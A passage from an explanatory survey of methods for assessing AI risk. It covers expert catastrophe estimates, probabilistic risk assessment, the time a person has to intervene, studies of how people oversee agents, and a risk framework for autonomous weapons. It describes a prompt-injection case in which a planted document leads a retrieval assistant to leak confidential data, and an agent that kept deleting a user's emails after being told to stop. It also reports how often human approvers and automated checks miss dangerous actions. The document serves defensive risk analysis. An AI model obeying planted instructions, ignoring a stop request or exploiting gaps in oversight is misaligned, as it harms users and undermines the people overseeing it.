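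| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The first three risks have the same average severity, but their chances of catastrophe differ by up to five percentage points. That gap is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.0% to 21.6% for competition.

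The experts expected mitigation to lower the average severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. They still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five risks more than 10%: three of those in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The chance of catastrophe from competition fell by more than half, but this doesn't show that safeguards work especially well against this risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that risks that start high have further to fall. They also described mitigation only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies.

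The study shows what a large group of informed people believed in late 2025. They disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, the figure that has drawn the most attention. Saeri and colleagues say the percentages summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

The percentages may be too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a survey about its risks, and each expert rated the subjects they knew best. Earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though these estimates are lower partly because they define catastrophe more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues report that their figures are within a factor of ten of estimates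 from forecasting platforms. But the Metaculus question they cite counts events with as few as 1,000 deaths, so the comparison is a weak check on their figures.

A panel that overestimates every risk could still rank them correctly, but different experts rated different risks. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, while 120 rated dangerous capabilities. One group may have been more pessimistic than the other, which could distort the ranking.

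The 18 figures also can't be added up. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If a single event would cause all 18 catastrophes, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this combined chance, and they think catastrophes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

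According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The paper cites two sets of guidelines for dams to support a similar statement. Applying them to AI means giving a panel's beliefs about a whole technology the same weight as an engineer's analysis of one structure. The comparison still suggests that a large overestimate would leave cause for concern, since even if the panel's figure were ten times too high, the chance of catastrophe would be 1%.

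### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a non-profit, assess one AI system at a time. Their framework adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, in which they break a rare accident into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. AI systems lack the failure statistics that hardware has, so the framework uses broad bands instead of precise probabilities.

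Its harm severity levels (HSL) run from 1 to 6.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| HSL-2 Tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more | A plane crash |
| HSL-3 Severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more | Hurricane Katrina |
| HSL-4 Devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more | The Iraq War |
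| HSL-5 Extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more | The Second World War |
| HSL-6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more | A third world war |

The boundaries between levels come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. Before rounding, the first boundary is 21 deaths, the second is 21 × 34 = 714, and the third is 714 × 55 = 39,270. The bands therefore get wider, from a 35-fold range of deaths in HSL-2 to a range of more than 140-fold in HSL-5. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this spacing to reflect how harm from AI can cascade through society, but the formula isn't based on measurements of such cascades.

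The $40 billion threshold for HSL-4 looks like a misprint for $400 billion. At $10 million per death, 40,000 deaths come to $400 billion, and a $40 billion threshold would put Katrina in HSL-4 by cost. A column for job losses has a similar problem, since it drops from 12 million people out of work at HSL-4 to 15,000 at HSL-5.

The likelihood levels (LL) run from 0 to 8. LL-8 covers chances of 1 in 10 or more, and each level below it is ten times less likely, down to LL-1, which covers 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. LL-0 covers practically impossible events, with chances below 1 in a trillion. Chances between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million have no level.

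Wisakanto and colleagues give everyday examples to help assessors judge small chances, but they put some at the wrong level. They use rolling a double six three times in a row to illustrate LL-6, which covers 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The true chance is about 1 in 47,000, which belongs in LL-4. They also swap the levels for being dealt four of a kind and a straight flush in poker.

To build a scenario, assessors take one feature of the system at a time, such as a capability, an area of knowledge or access to a tool. They ask what harm would be possible if that feature were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. The system might cause harm by doing something well, such as devising a new scam, or by doing something badly, such as mismanaging a power plant. The assessors then write out the steps from the system to the harm, working forwards from the feature or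 backwards from the harm. Possible starting events in CARMA's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* include an attacker getting past a model's safeguards, a factual error by the model and a sudden jump in its abilities.

One of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples is an assistant that answers questions using a store of documents. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant later reads it and sends confidential data to the attacker. Suppose the assessors make these estimates for the coming year:

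- There is a 20% chance that an attacker gets a document into the store.
- If that happens, there is a 30% chance that the assistant follows the instructions. Tests in which people deliberately attack the system could provide evidence for this figure.
- If the assistant follows them, there is a 10% chance that the data gets out before a safeguard stops it.

Multiplying the three gives 0.6%, which is LL-6. Suppose that four in five such leaks would cost between $10 million and $200 million, and the rest would cost more. Each likelihood level applies to a particular severity, so the scenario has two entries. The smaller loss (HSL-1) has a 0.48% chance and the larger one (HSL-2) a 0.12% chance. Both are still LL-6 because the bands are wide. The framework's grid converts these pairs into risk levels of 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 9, and the summary report shows the higher one.

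Small errors multiply along the chain. If each of the three estimates should have been twice as high, the true chance of a leak is 4.8%, which is eight times the original figure and one likelihood level higher. The steps can also depend on each other, as threat and vulnerability do. An attacker skilled enough to plant the document may be better than average at avoiding the safeguards, in which case the 10% estimate is too low.

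When a team does the assessment, its members make separate estimates, discuss large differences and then use the highest remaining estimate. This guards against underestimating a risk, but it also tends to produce higher levels than one person would report for the same system. Examining more scenarios can raise the result but never lower it, because the report shows the highest level found. A quick assessment and a thorough one are therefore not directly comparable.

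The framework is still at an early stage. CARMA's *The PRA for AI Workbook Tool* calls the spreadsheet version, released in November 2024, an alpha and lists a detailed case study among planned additions. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for events that have never happened are very hard to validate, and that another team might not reproduce them exactly. They require assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind each step, so a reviewer who doubts the 10% in the document example can replace it and see whether the risk level changes.

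## Autonomy and the time left for a person to intervene

The last step in the planted-document example was a 10% chance that confidential data gets out before a safeguard stops it. If the safeguard is a person, that chance depends on how long the person takes to react and how long the leak takes to finish. An assessor who knows neither time may use a score for the system's autonomy instead. That score is easy to assign, but it may not show whether the person has enough time to stop the leak.

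### What an autonomy score combines

Autonomy scales tend to merge four questions: who approves an action, whether anyone is watching, whether that person understands what they see, and whether they can still undo it. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay for the US National Defense University, proposes a five-level scale that gives each level one system function, one human role and one main danger. At level 3, the system carries out limited tasks under supervision, and the danger is that the supervisor watches passively. But an operator who follows the system closely and one who has left the room would both count as supervising at level 3. The essay argues that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases, which is a good reason to score engagement separately.

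Labels for human oversight have a similar gap, because they describe who may intervene but not how quickly that person must act. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the type of oversight to the level of risk. People "in the loop" guide or correct the decisions of medium- and high-risk systems in real time, while people "on the loop" monitor low-risk systems and step in when something looks wrong. A supervisor who reviews a bank's flagged payments is on the loop whether the review happens within five minutes or once a week.

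Some autonomy scales don't consider human involvement at all. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) grades autonomy from 0 to 3 by the kind of program. Simple rules are at level 0, image classifiers at level 1, agents that learn by interacting with an environment at level 2, and human-level AI at level 3. A learning agent is at level 2 whether it plays video games or runs a chemical plant.

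High autonomy and high stakes often occur separately. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude rate almost a million actions by AI agents from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy. Routine health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk, one of the highest risk scores. The ratings are Claude's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulated. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

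A person can also have less control over an agent than its written permissions suggest. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An assessor who had read only her instruction would have recorded that a person approved every action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, lists such problems separately: errors that nobody notices, agents that users can't easily pause or redirect, and agents that return control only after they have acted.

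### The timely-intervention indicators

Williams and Yampolskiy don't use their autonomy scale to judge whether people can step in. They use four other indicators.

| Indicator | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | How long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect | Order of magnitude, such as seconds, minutes or hours |
| Observability | How well people can see what is going on inside the system | 0 (a complete black box) to 5 (trivial to understand) |
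| Human attention | How much an operator monitors the system when nothing seems wrong | Hours per day, or the time between checks |
| Correctability | How easily an operator can deal with a failure | 0 (impossible) to 5 (trivial) |

One of their worked cases is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its movements take effect within seconds, and its owner may not check on it for weeks. It scores 3 for observability and 5 for correctability, because the owner can reset it, replace it or sweep the floor by hand. Another case is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which acts within milliseconds and also goes weeks without a check. HAL scores 1 for observability because it can lie to the crew, and 0 for correctability because the crew can hardly switch it off. Both time delays are very short, so the large difference in danger comes from the other indicators and from what each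 machine controls.

Williams and Yampolskiy use the indicators in rules rather than combining them into a number. If the delay is very small and either observability or attention is poor, they recommend an extra monitoring system, unless the effects are trivial. If correctability is low and nobody can take the system offline, they recommend a backup that doesn't use AI.

Correctability measures how easily people can deal with the faulty system, not how easily they can undo the harm. Williams and Yampolskiy note that after they wrote the Roomba case, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. This was more harm than they had thought such a robot could cause. The owner could easily have switched the robot off or replaced it, so the correctability score would still be 5. An assessor therefore needs to record separately whether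 the harm is reversible.

The intervention window can be shorter than the time delay because it starts only when someone could detect a problem. If an AI's output takes ten minutes to do harm but the first visible sign appears after eight, the window is two minutes. The other indicators affect how long a person takes to respond. Attention can matter more than skill. If an operator checks a screen once an hour and a ten-minute window opens at a random moment, the chance that a check falls inside the window is one in six, however skilled the operator is.

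### The chance that a person is too late

These quantities fit into a simple formula:

Probability of harm = probability that a harmful action starts × probability that the human response takes longer than the intervention window

The response time runs from the first detectable sign until the person's correction takes effect. It includes noticing the sign, working out what it means, deciding what to do and doing it. The second probability applies to cases where a harmful action has started, so figures from calm, well-staffed drills may be too optimistic.

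Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. Assessors estimate a 6% chance per year that the agent starts paying a fraudster's account. The first such payment triggers an alert, and the bank holds every payment for 10 minutes, during which an employee can cancel it. Half of the responses take less than 6 minutes, but some take far longer. The assessors model this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the response times follow a bell curve. With a median of 6 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.8 for the logarithms, about two-thirds of responses take between 2.7 and 13.4 minutes.

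To find the chance of a late response, the assessors take the natural logarithm of 10 ÷ 6, which is 0.51, and divide it by 0.8. This puts the window 0.64 standard deviations above the median. About 26% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the yearly chance of harm is 26% of 6%, or about 1.6%. The table shows the result for other windows.

| Intervention window | Chance that the response is too late | Yearly chance of harm |
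|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 92% | 5.5% |
| 6 minutes | 50% | 3.0% |
| 10 minutes | 26% | 1.6% |
| 30 minutes | 2% | 0.1% |

The agent and the employees are the same in every row. An autonomy scale would give all four cases the same level, although the chance of harm differs about 40-fold.

Employees usually respond within the 10-minute window, but more than a quarter of their responses are too late. An assessor who compared only the mean response time of 8.3 minutes with the window would overlook these late responses.

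The length of the window also determines which improvement is worth paying for. If the company halves the median response time to 3 minutes, the yearly chance of harm with a 10-minute hold falls by three-quarters, to 0.4%. With a 2-minute hold, it falls only from 5.5% to 4.2%. Halving the chance that the agent pays a fraudster would reduce the chance of harm with a 2-minute hold further, to about 2.7%.

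For a given spread, the result depends only on the ratio of the window to the median response time. If the median rises to 30 minutes at night, a 10-minute hold gives the same 5.5% as a 2-minute hold during the day. An attacker who knows this will strike at night, just as the attackers in the infrastructure example struck when the defences were down, so assessors should use the night-time figure rather than a whole-day average.

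The formula also shows why autonomy sometimes reduces risk. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system responds when a pilot would have too little time to react. Where nobody can estimate response times, some schemes replace the second probability with a few broad classes, such as the controllability classes for cars and the military's software control categories.

### Damage that grows until someone regains control

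Scharre (2016) argued that an operator may be unable to prevent a failure but can still limit the damage by intervening afterwards. His report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defined damage potential as the damage a failing system could do before an operator corrects it. Damage potential depends on the inherent hazard of the task and its surroundings, and on the time between the failure and the correction. For example, an autonomous car has a much lower inherent hazard on a closed track than on a crowded street.

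Scharre used much the same three types of control as Hobbs and Li, but focused on how each affects the time a person has to intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon, which waits for approval between tasks, might make one bad strike if it picks a wrong target, while a fully autonomous one might keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. The damage a weapon could do also depends on how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

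The type of control is only a rough guide to the time a person has to intervene. Scharre described a steering wheel in an autonomous car travelling at highway speed in dense traffic as "merely the illusion of control", particularly if the driver isn't paying attention. The same wheel could be a useful safeguard in a slow car with an attentive driver. A thermostat is fully autonomous while its owner is out, but supervised if the owner can monitor and adjust it from a phone.

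In the payments example, suppose the agent sends the fraudster $50,000 a minute until an employee stops it and cancels every payment still on hold. With a 10-minute hold, the company loses five minutes' worth of payments, or $250,000, if the employee responds after 15 minutes, and $1 million if the employee responds after 30. On the military scale, the first loss is Marginal and the second is Critical, so the severity category depends on the response time. If the agent paid ten times as fast, the loss would be ten times as large in either case.

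Copies of the same system share its flaws, which raises the total potential damage further. Scharre therefore advised militaries to estimate the combined damage that all autonomous weapons of one type in operation could do. If the company in the example runs the same agent in 20 subsidiaries and one forged invoice fools every copy, the employees must stop 20 streams of payments. They may also respond more slowly because all the alerts arrive at once.

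#### Counting autonomy twice

Autonomy can therefore affect both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Reflecting it in both ratings is correct, because whether a response comes too late is a separate question from how much is lost by then. Adding another factor for autonomy is a mistake if the ratings already account for response time.

Suppose the hold is 2 minutes and the assessors correctly calculate a 5.5% chance of harm. Under their scoring scheme, they then double the likelihood of harm from any system that acts without approval. The result is 11%, even though the agent has only a 6% chance of starting a harmful action. The error is obvious in percentages, but in ratings from 1 to 5 it would just look like a high score.

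Assessors double count in a less visible way when they calculate the likelihood of a late response and then rate the severity as if nobody ever responded. Suppose the company's account holds $5 million. With a 10-minute hold, a late response comes on average about 8 minutes after the first payment becomes final, by which time the company has lost roughly $390,000. Multiplying the 1.6% chance of a late response by the full $5 million overstates the expected loss nearly 13-fold.

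Assessors can avoid both errors by writing down which event their likelihood rating describes. They still have to account for human intervention if that event is the start of a harmful action, but a rating for harm that nobody prevented already includes it.

### How quickly drivers take over

The best evidence on human response times comes from cars that drive themselves but signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers and defines takeover time as the time from the signal until the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake. An earlier analysis it cites, covering 520 cases, found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

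Conditions explain part of this range. In one simulator experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and tended to respond more slowly during mentally demanding activities. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of only 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real vehicles. A response time from one setting may therefore be badly wrong for another.

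The distributions are also skewed, as in the payments example, and a minority of drivers take far longer than average. Liang and colleagues warn that a car designed around the mean gives those drivers too little time. They also found that more warning isn't always better, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They recommend predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer, instead of giving everyone the same fixed time.

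Danger can continue after a person takes control. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars whose driver-assistance systems require constant supervision. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They measured the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to collide at their current speeds. In 78.5% of cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

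These figures show that a response time measured up to the driver's first action is too short for the formula, which needs the time until the action takes effect. The takeovers didn't necessarily make things worse, since drivers often take over because the gap is shrinking.

People can also notice a problem quickly and still fail to correct it. Scharre cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice disabled its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. They noticed that the airspeed readings were lost within 11 seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and put it into a stall, and all 228 people on board died.

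### Whether people notice an agent's mistakes

In most takeover experiments, an alarm prompts the driver to act. People who supervise AI agents often get no alarm, so they first have to notice that something is wrong. Decades of research on automation suggest that this is hard. People monitor a system less closely if it is usually right, and they tend to accept its suggestions instead of looking for evidence themselves, which is called automation bias.

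Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people oversee a coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with it. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

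Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the supervision works. Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

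Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect, but careful checking also takes time. This creates a conflict in the formula, because telling supervisors to respond faster makes a late response less likely but may also make them overlook more problems.

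A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a new interface for checking the work of a web-browsing agent, which lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study's 12 participants found errors faster with the new interface than with the old one, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that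 the agent's process had looked reasonable.

#### Asking for approval

A system that asks for approval before each action gives people as much time as they need, so lack of time can't explain a wrong decision. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of these (96 of 238).

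Not all of those approvals were mistakes. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. The share falls to 32% if that action is excluded. But 12 of the 34 participants let the assistant read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work file.

Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. In another group, an AI model approved some actions automatically and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven of the excessive actions, and participants approved 46% of them. A third group could set rules in advance to allow an action, forbid it or ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

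Professionals did even worse in a test with dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects.

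An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison (2026), a blogger who writes about AI tools, agreed that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still missed 11%. Human review would have added little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if the two safeguards had failed independently. An assessor who multiplied the two failure rates would therefore overestimate how well the safeguards work together.

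Part of the problem is that people often see too little to judge the action they are asked to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found that most approval requests show just the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script, which could contain anything. The paper also examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 they had approved a request that told them too little. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often review succeeds.

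People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to supervise an agent less closely as their confidence in it grew, and several said they didn't always read its reasoning closely. In Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, new users let the coding agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. The data don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm, and 17% of them happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

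#### Adding missed problems to the formula

The lognormal curve in the payments example assumes that an employee always responds eventually, but these studies suggest that people often never respond because they don't notice the problem. A missed problem counts as a late response however long the window is, so assessors should add the share of problems that people miss to the share they notice too late.

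If the bank's alert is so vague that employees recognise only 39% of fraudulent payments, the yearly chance of harm with a 10-minute hold rises from 1.6% to about 4.3%. Even an unlimited hold could not bring it below 3.6%, because employees would still miss the other 61%. The 39% matches the share of hidden defects that participants fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

The company might instead require an employee to approve every payment. The time to intervene is then unlimited, and only the approval decisions matter. The table shows the yearly chance of harm if the employees, or an automated check, performed as in the experiments.

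| Who approves the payments | Harmful actions let through | Yearly chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| People who perform like Anthropic's testers | 86% | 5.2% |
| People who perform like Yan's participants | 40% | 2.4% |
| A check that performs like Anthropic's | 11% | 0.7% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, because dangerous commands, excessive requests and fraudulent payments differ. Still, an approval step staffed by people like Anthropic's testers would leave the company almost as exposed as it would be with a 2-minute hold and no approvals. The version with approvals would score much lower on most autonomy scales.

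A company can measure its own catch rate by planting harmless test payments, as Anthropic did with commands, and recording how many of them employees catch and how quickly. The tests should also come late in a shift, after employees have approved dozens of genuine payments.

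## Predictability and how much is known about the system

Planted test payments can show a company how well its safeguards work only if the agent and the employees later behave as they did in the tests. They may behave differently, so risk scores often include predictability. But people call a system unpredictable for at least three reasons. It may give different results for the same task, it may fail in conditions unlike those in its tests, or its operators may be unable to explain what it does.

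These problems can occur separately. A slot machine's results vary from pull to pull, but its owner understands it fully and knows roughly what it will pay out in a year. An image classifier may give the same photograph the same label every time, yet fail in fog for reasons nobody can explain. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) lists the three problems separately and argues that the US military's usual measure of whether a technology is ready for use overlooks them.

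### Different results for the same task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency by giving AI agents each task five times. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so assessors have to read the score alongside the agent's accuracy. With only five attempts, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average about 0.2, although its score over thousands of attempts would be close to 0.

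The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The 165 GAIA tasks involve browsing the web and working with files, while τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words where they could. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and the load on the servers.

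Consistency was low for every model, and agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another attempt. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The order can matter a great deal, for example when an agent needs to back up files before deleting them.

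Variation between attempts is the easiest kind of unpredictability to include in a risk score. If an agent consistently sends 2% of payments to the wrong account, the probability of an error is 2%, and that figure already includes the variation. Adding points for variation would count it twice, which could happen in a formula that scores non-determinism as one of ten factors.

### Conditions unlike the tests

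To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its accuracy under normal ones, capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. To change the conditions, they made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and reworded the instructions in five ways.

Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or formats changed. Scores were lower when requests were reworded, and the effect varied widely between models. An agent that correctly handles "cancel my subscription" may fail when a customer writes "end my plan", even if it keeps working well when a connection breaks.

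A robustness score covers only the changes the testers thought of. Browne and Bailey give the example of a target-recognition system that works very well in clear weather but fails in fog or against camouflage. A single successful field demonstration might not reveal this weakness. Rabanser and colleagues also left out deliberate attacks, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, treats as a separate kind of robustness. A good score on reworded instructions is therefore no evidence that an agent will resist instructions planted by an attacker.

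### Behaviour that operators cannot explain

The third problem is the hardest to measure. Williams and Yampolskiy's observability scale relies on the assessor's judgement. Assessors could instead show operators new cases, ask what the system will do in each, and count the correct predictions. Operators might pass such a test without being able to explain the system's behaviour. For example, they may know that a vehicle brakes for shadows but not why. Their predictions would then be least reliable in situations they had never seen.

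Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean whether an agent's own confidence indicates when it will fail. They asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task, then checked the ratings for calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that tasks rated at 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that confidence is higher for successes than for failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone choose which results to check.

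Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A company that has an employee review only an agent's low-confidence payments may therefore be checking the wrong ones.

Errors in a test can also make an agent look less predictable than it is. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and almost all the agents scored better on predictability when Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

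### A risk framework for autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose a way to assess such weapons that treats predictability as one consideration among many. They adapt a framework that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for climate risk. The framework has four determinants of risk, each with several components called drivers.

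| Determinant | Meaning | Examples of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A possible source of harm | Autonomy, learning during use, explosive payload, long range |
| Exposure | What is within reach of the hazard | Civilians, troops, power plants, groundwater |
| Vulnerability | What makes those people or things easier to harm | Disability, being unable to leave, poor training |
| Response | Measures that reduce the risk | Remote deactivation, time limits, geographical limits, audits |

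Vulnerability here is a property of the people and things exposed, not of the system, so an assessor who copies the rating from a computer security assessment will rate the wrong thing.

Drivers can interact in three ways. They aggregate when they are independent and each contributes to the risk, as a software fault and a badly trained crew might. They compound when one changes the effect of another, as when a larger payload is more dangerous near a crowd. They cascade when one sets off the next, as when a malfunction leads to a series of unintended strikes. Adding up the drivers' scores is reasonable for the first kind but can miss much of the danger in the other two.

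Blanchard and colleagues also consider risks from outside the weapon, such as political pressure to use it before testing is complete. Regulation can also create risks, for example if a strict rule keeps a military from using a weapon that would have complied better with the laws of war.

Assessors use all this to judge the severity and probability of harm, then look up the result in a matrix. The paper labels the probabilities as percentages, but they run from 0 to 1.

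| Severity | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Blanchard and colleagues present the matrix as a starting point, and it would need work before use. It rates a 19% chance of Serious harm as Negligible but a 21% chance as High. They also leave assessors to decide how the four determinants translate into the two ratings. Hazard and response affect both ratings, so assessors could again easily count them twice.

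#### Rating the knowledge behind a judgement

Two assessors can give the same probability when one has years of field data and the other has a few simulations. Blanchard and colleagues therefore add a separate rating, taken from the risk researcher Terje Aven, of whether the background knowledge behind each judgement is strong, medium or weak. Assessors consider whether relevant data exist, whether the assumptions are sound, how well people understand the system, whether experts agree, and whether anyone has looked for surprises.

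Weak knowledge can raise the assessed risk. In the paper's example, assessors give a weapon a probability of 0 to 0.20 of attacking the wrong target, but their knowledge is weak. They give an adversary's attack on the weapon's software a probability of 0.20 to 0.40, based on strong knowledge. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the two risks could be equivalent, which amounts to moving the first up one probability column.

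That move raises the level of a Serious harm from Negligible to High and that of a Moderate harm from Negligible to Low, but doesn't change the level of a Light or Minimal harm. The example adjusts only the probability, although the knowledge behind a severity rating can be just as weak.

### Whether an unpredictable weapon can be acceptable

Blanchard and colleagues argue that a highly unpredictable weapon or weapon component might be acceptable under certain conditions if its impact is negligible. This matches their matrix, where the whole bottom row is rated Negligible. They add that a system's hardware and software limit what it can do, and therefore how unpredictable it can be.

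The argument works only if assessors can be confident that the impact will stay negligible. A small battery or the lack of a warhead can provide that confidence, because neither depends on the software behaving well. A record of harmless behaviour is much weaker evidence, because an unpredictable system may behave differently in future.

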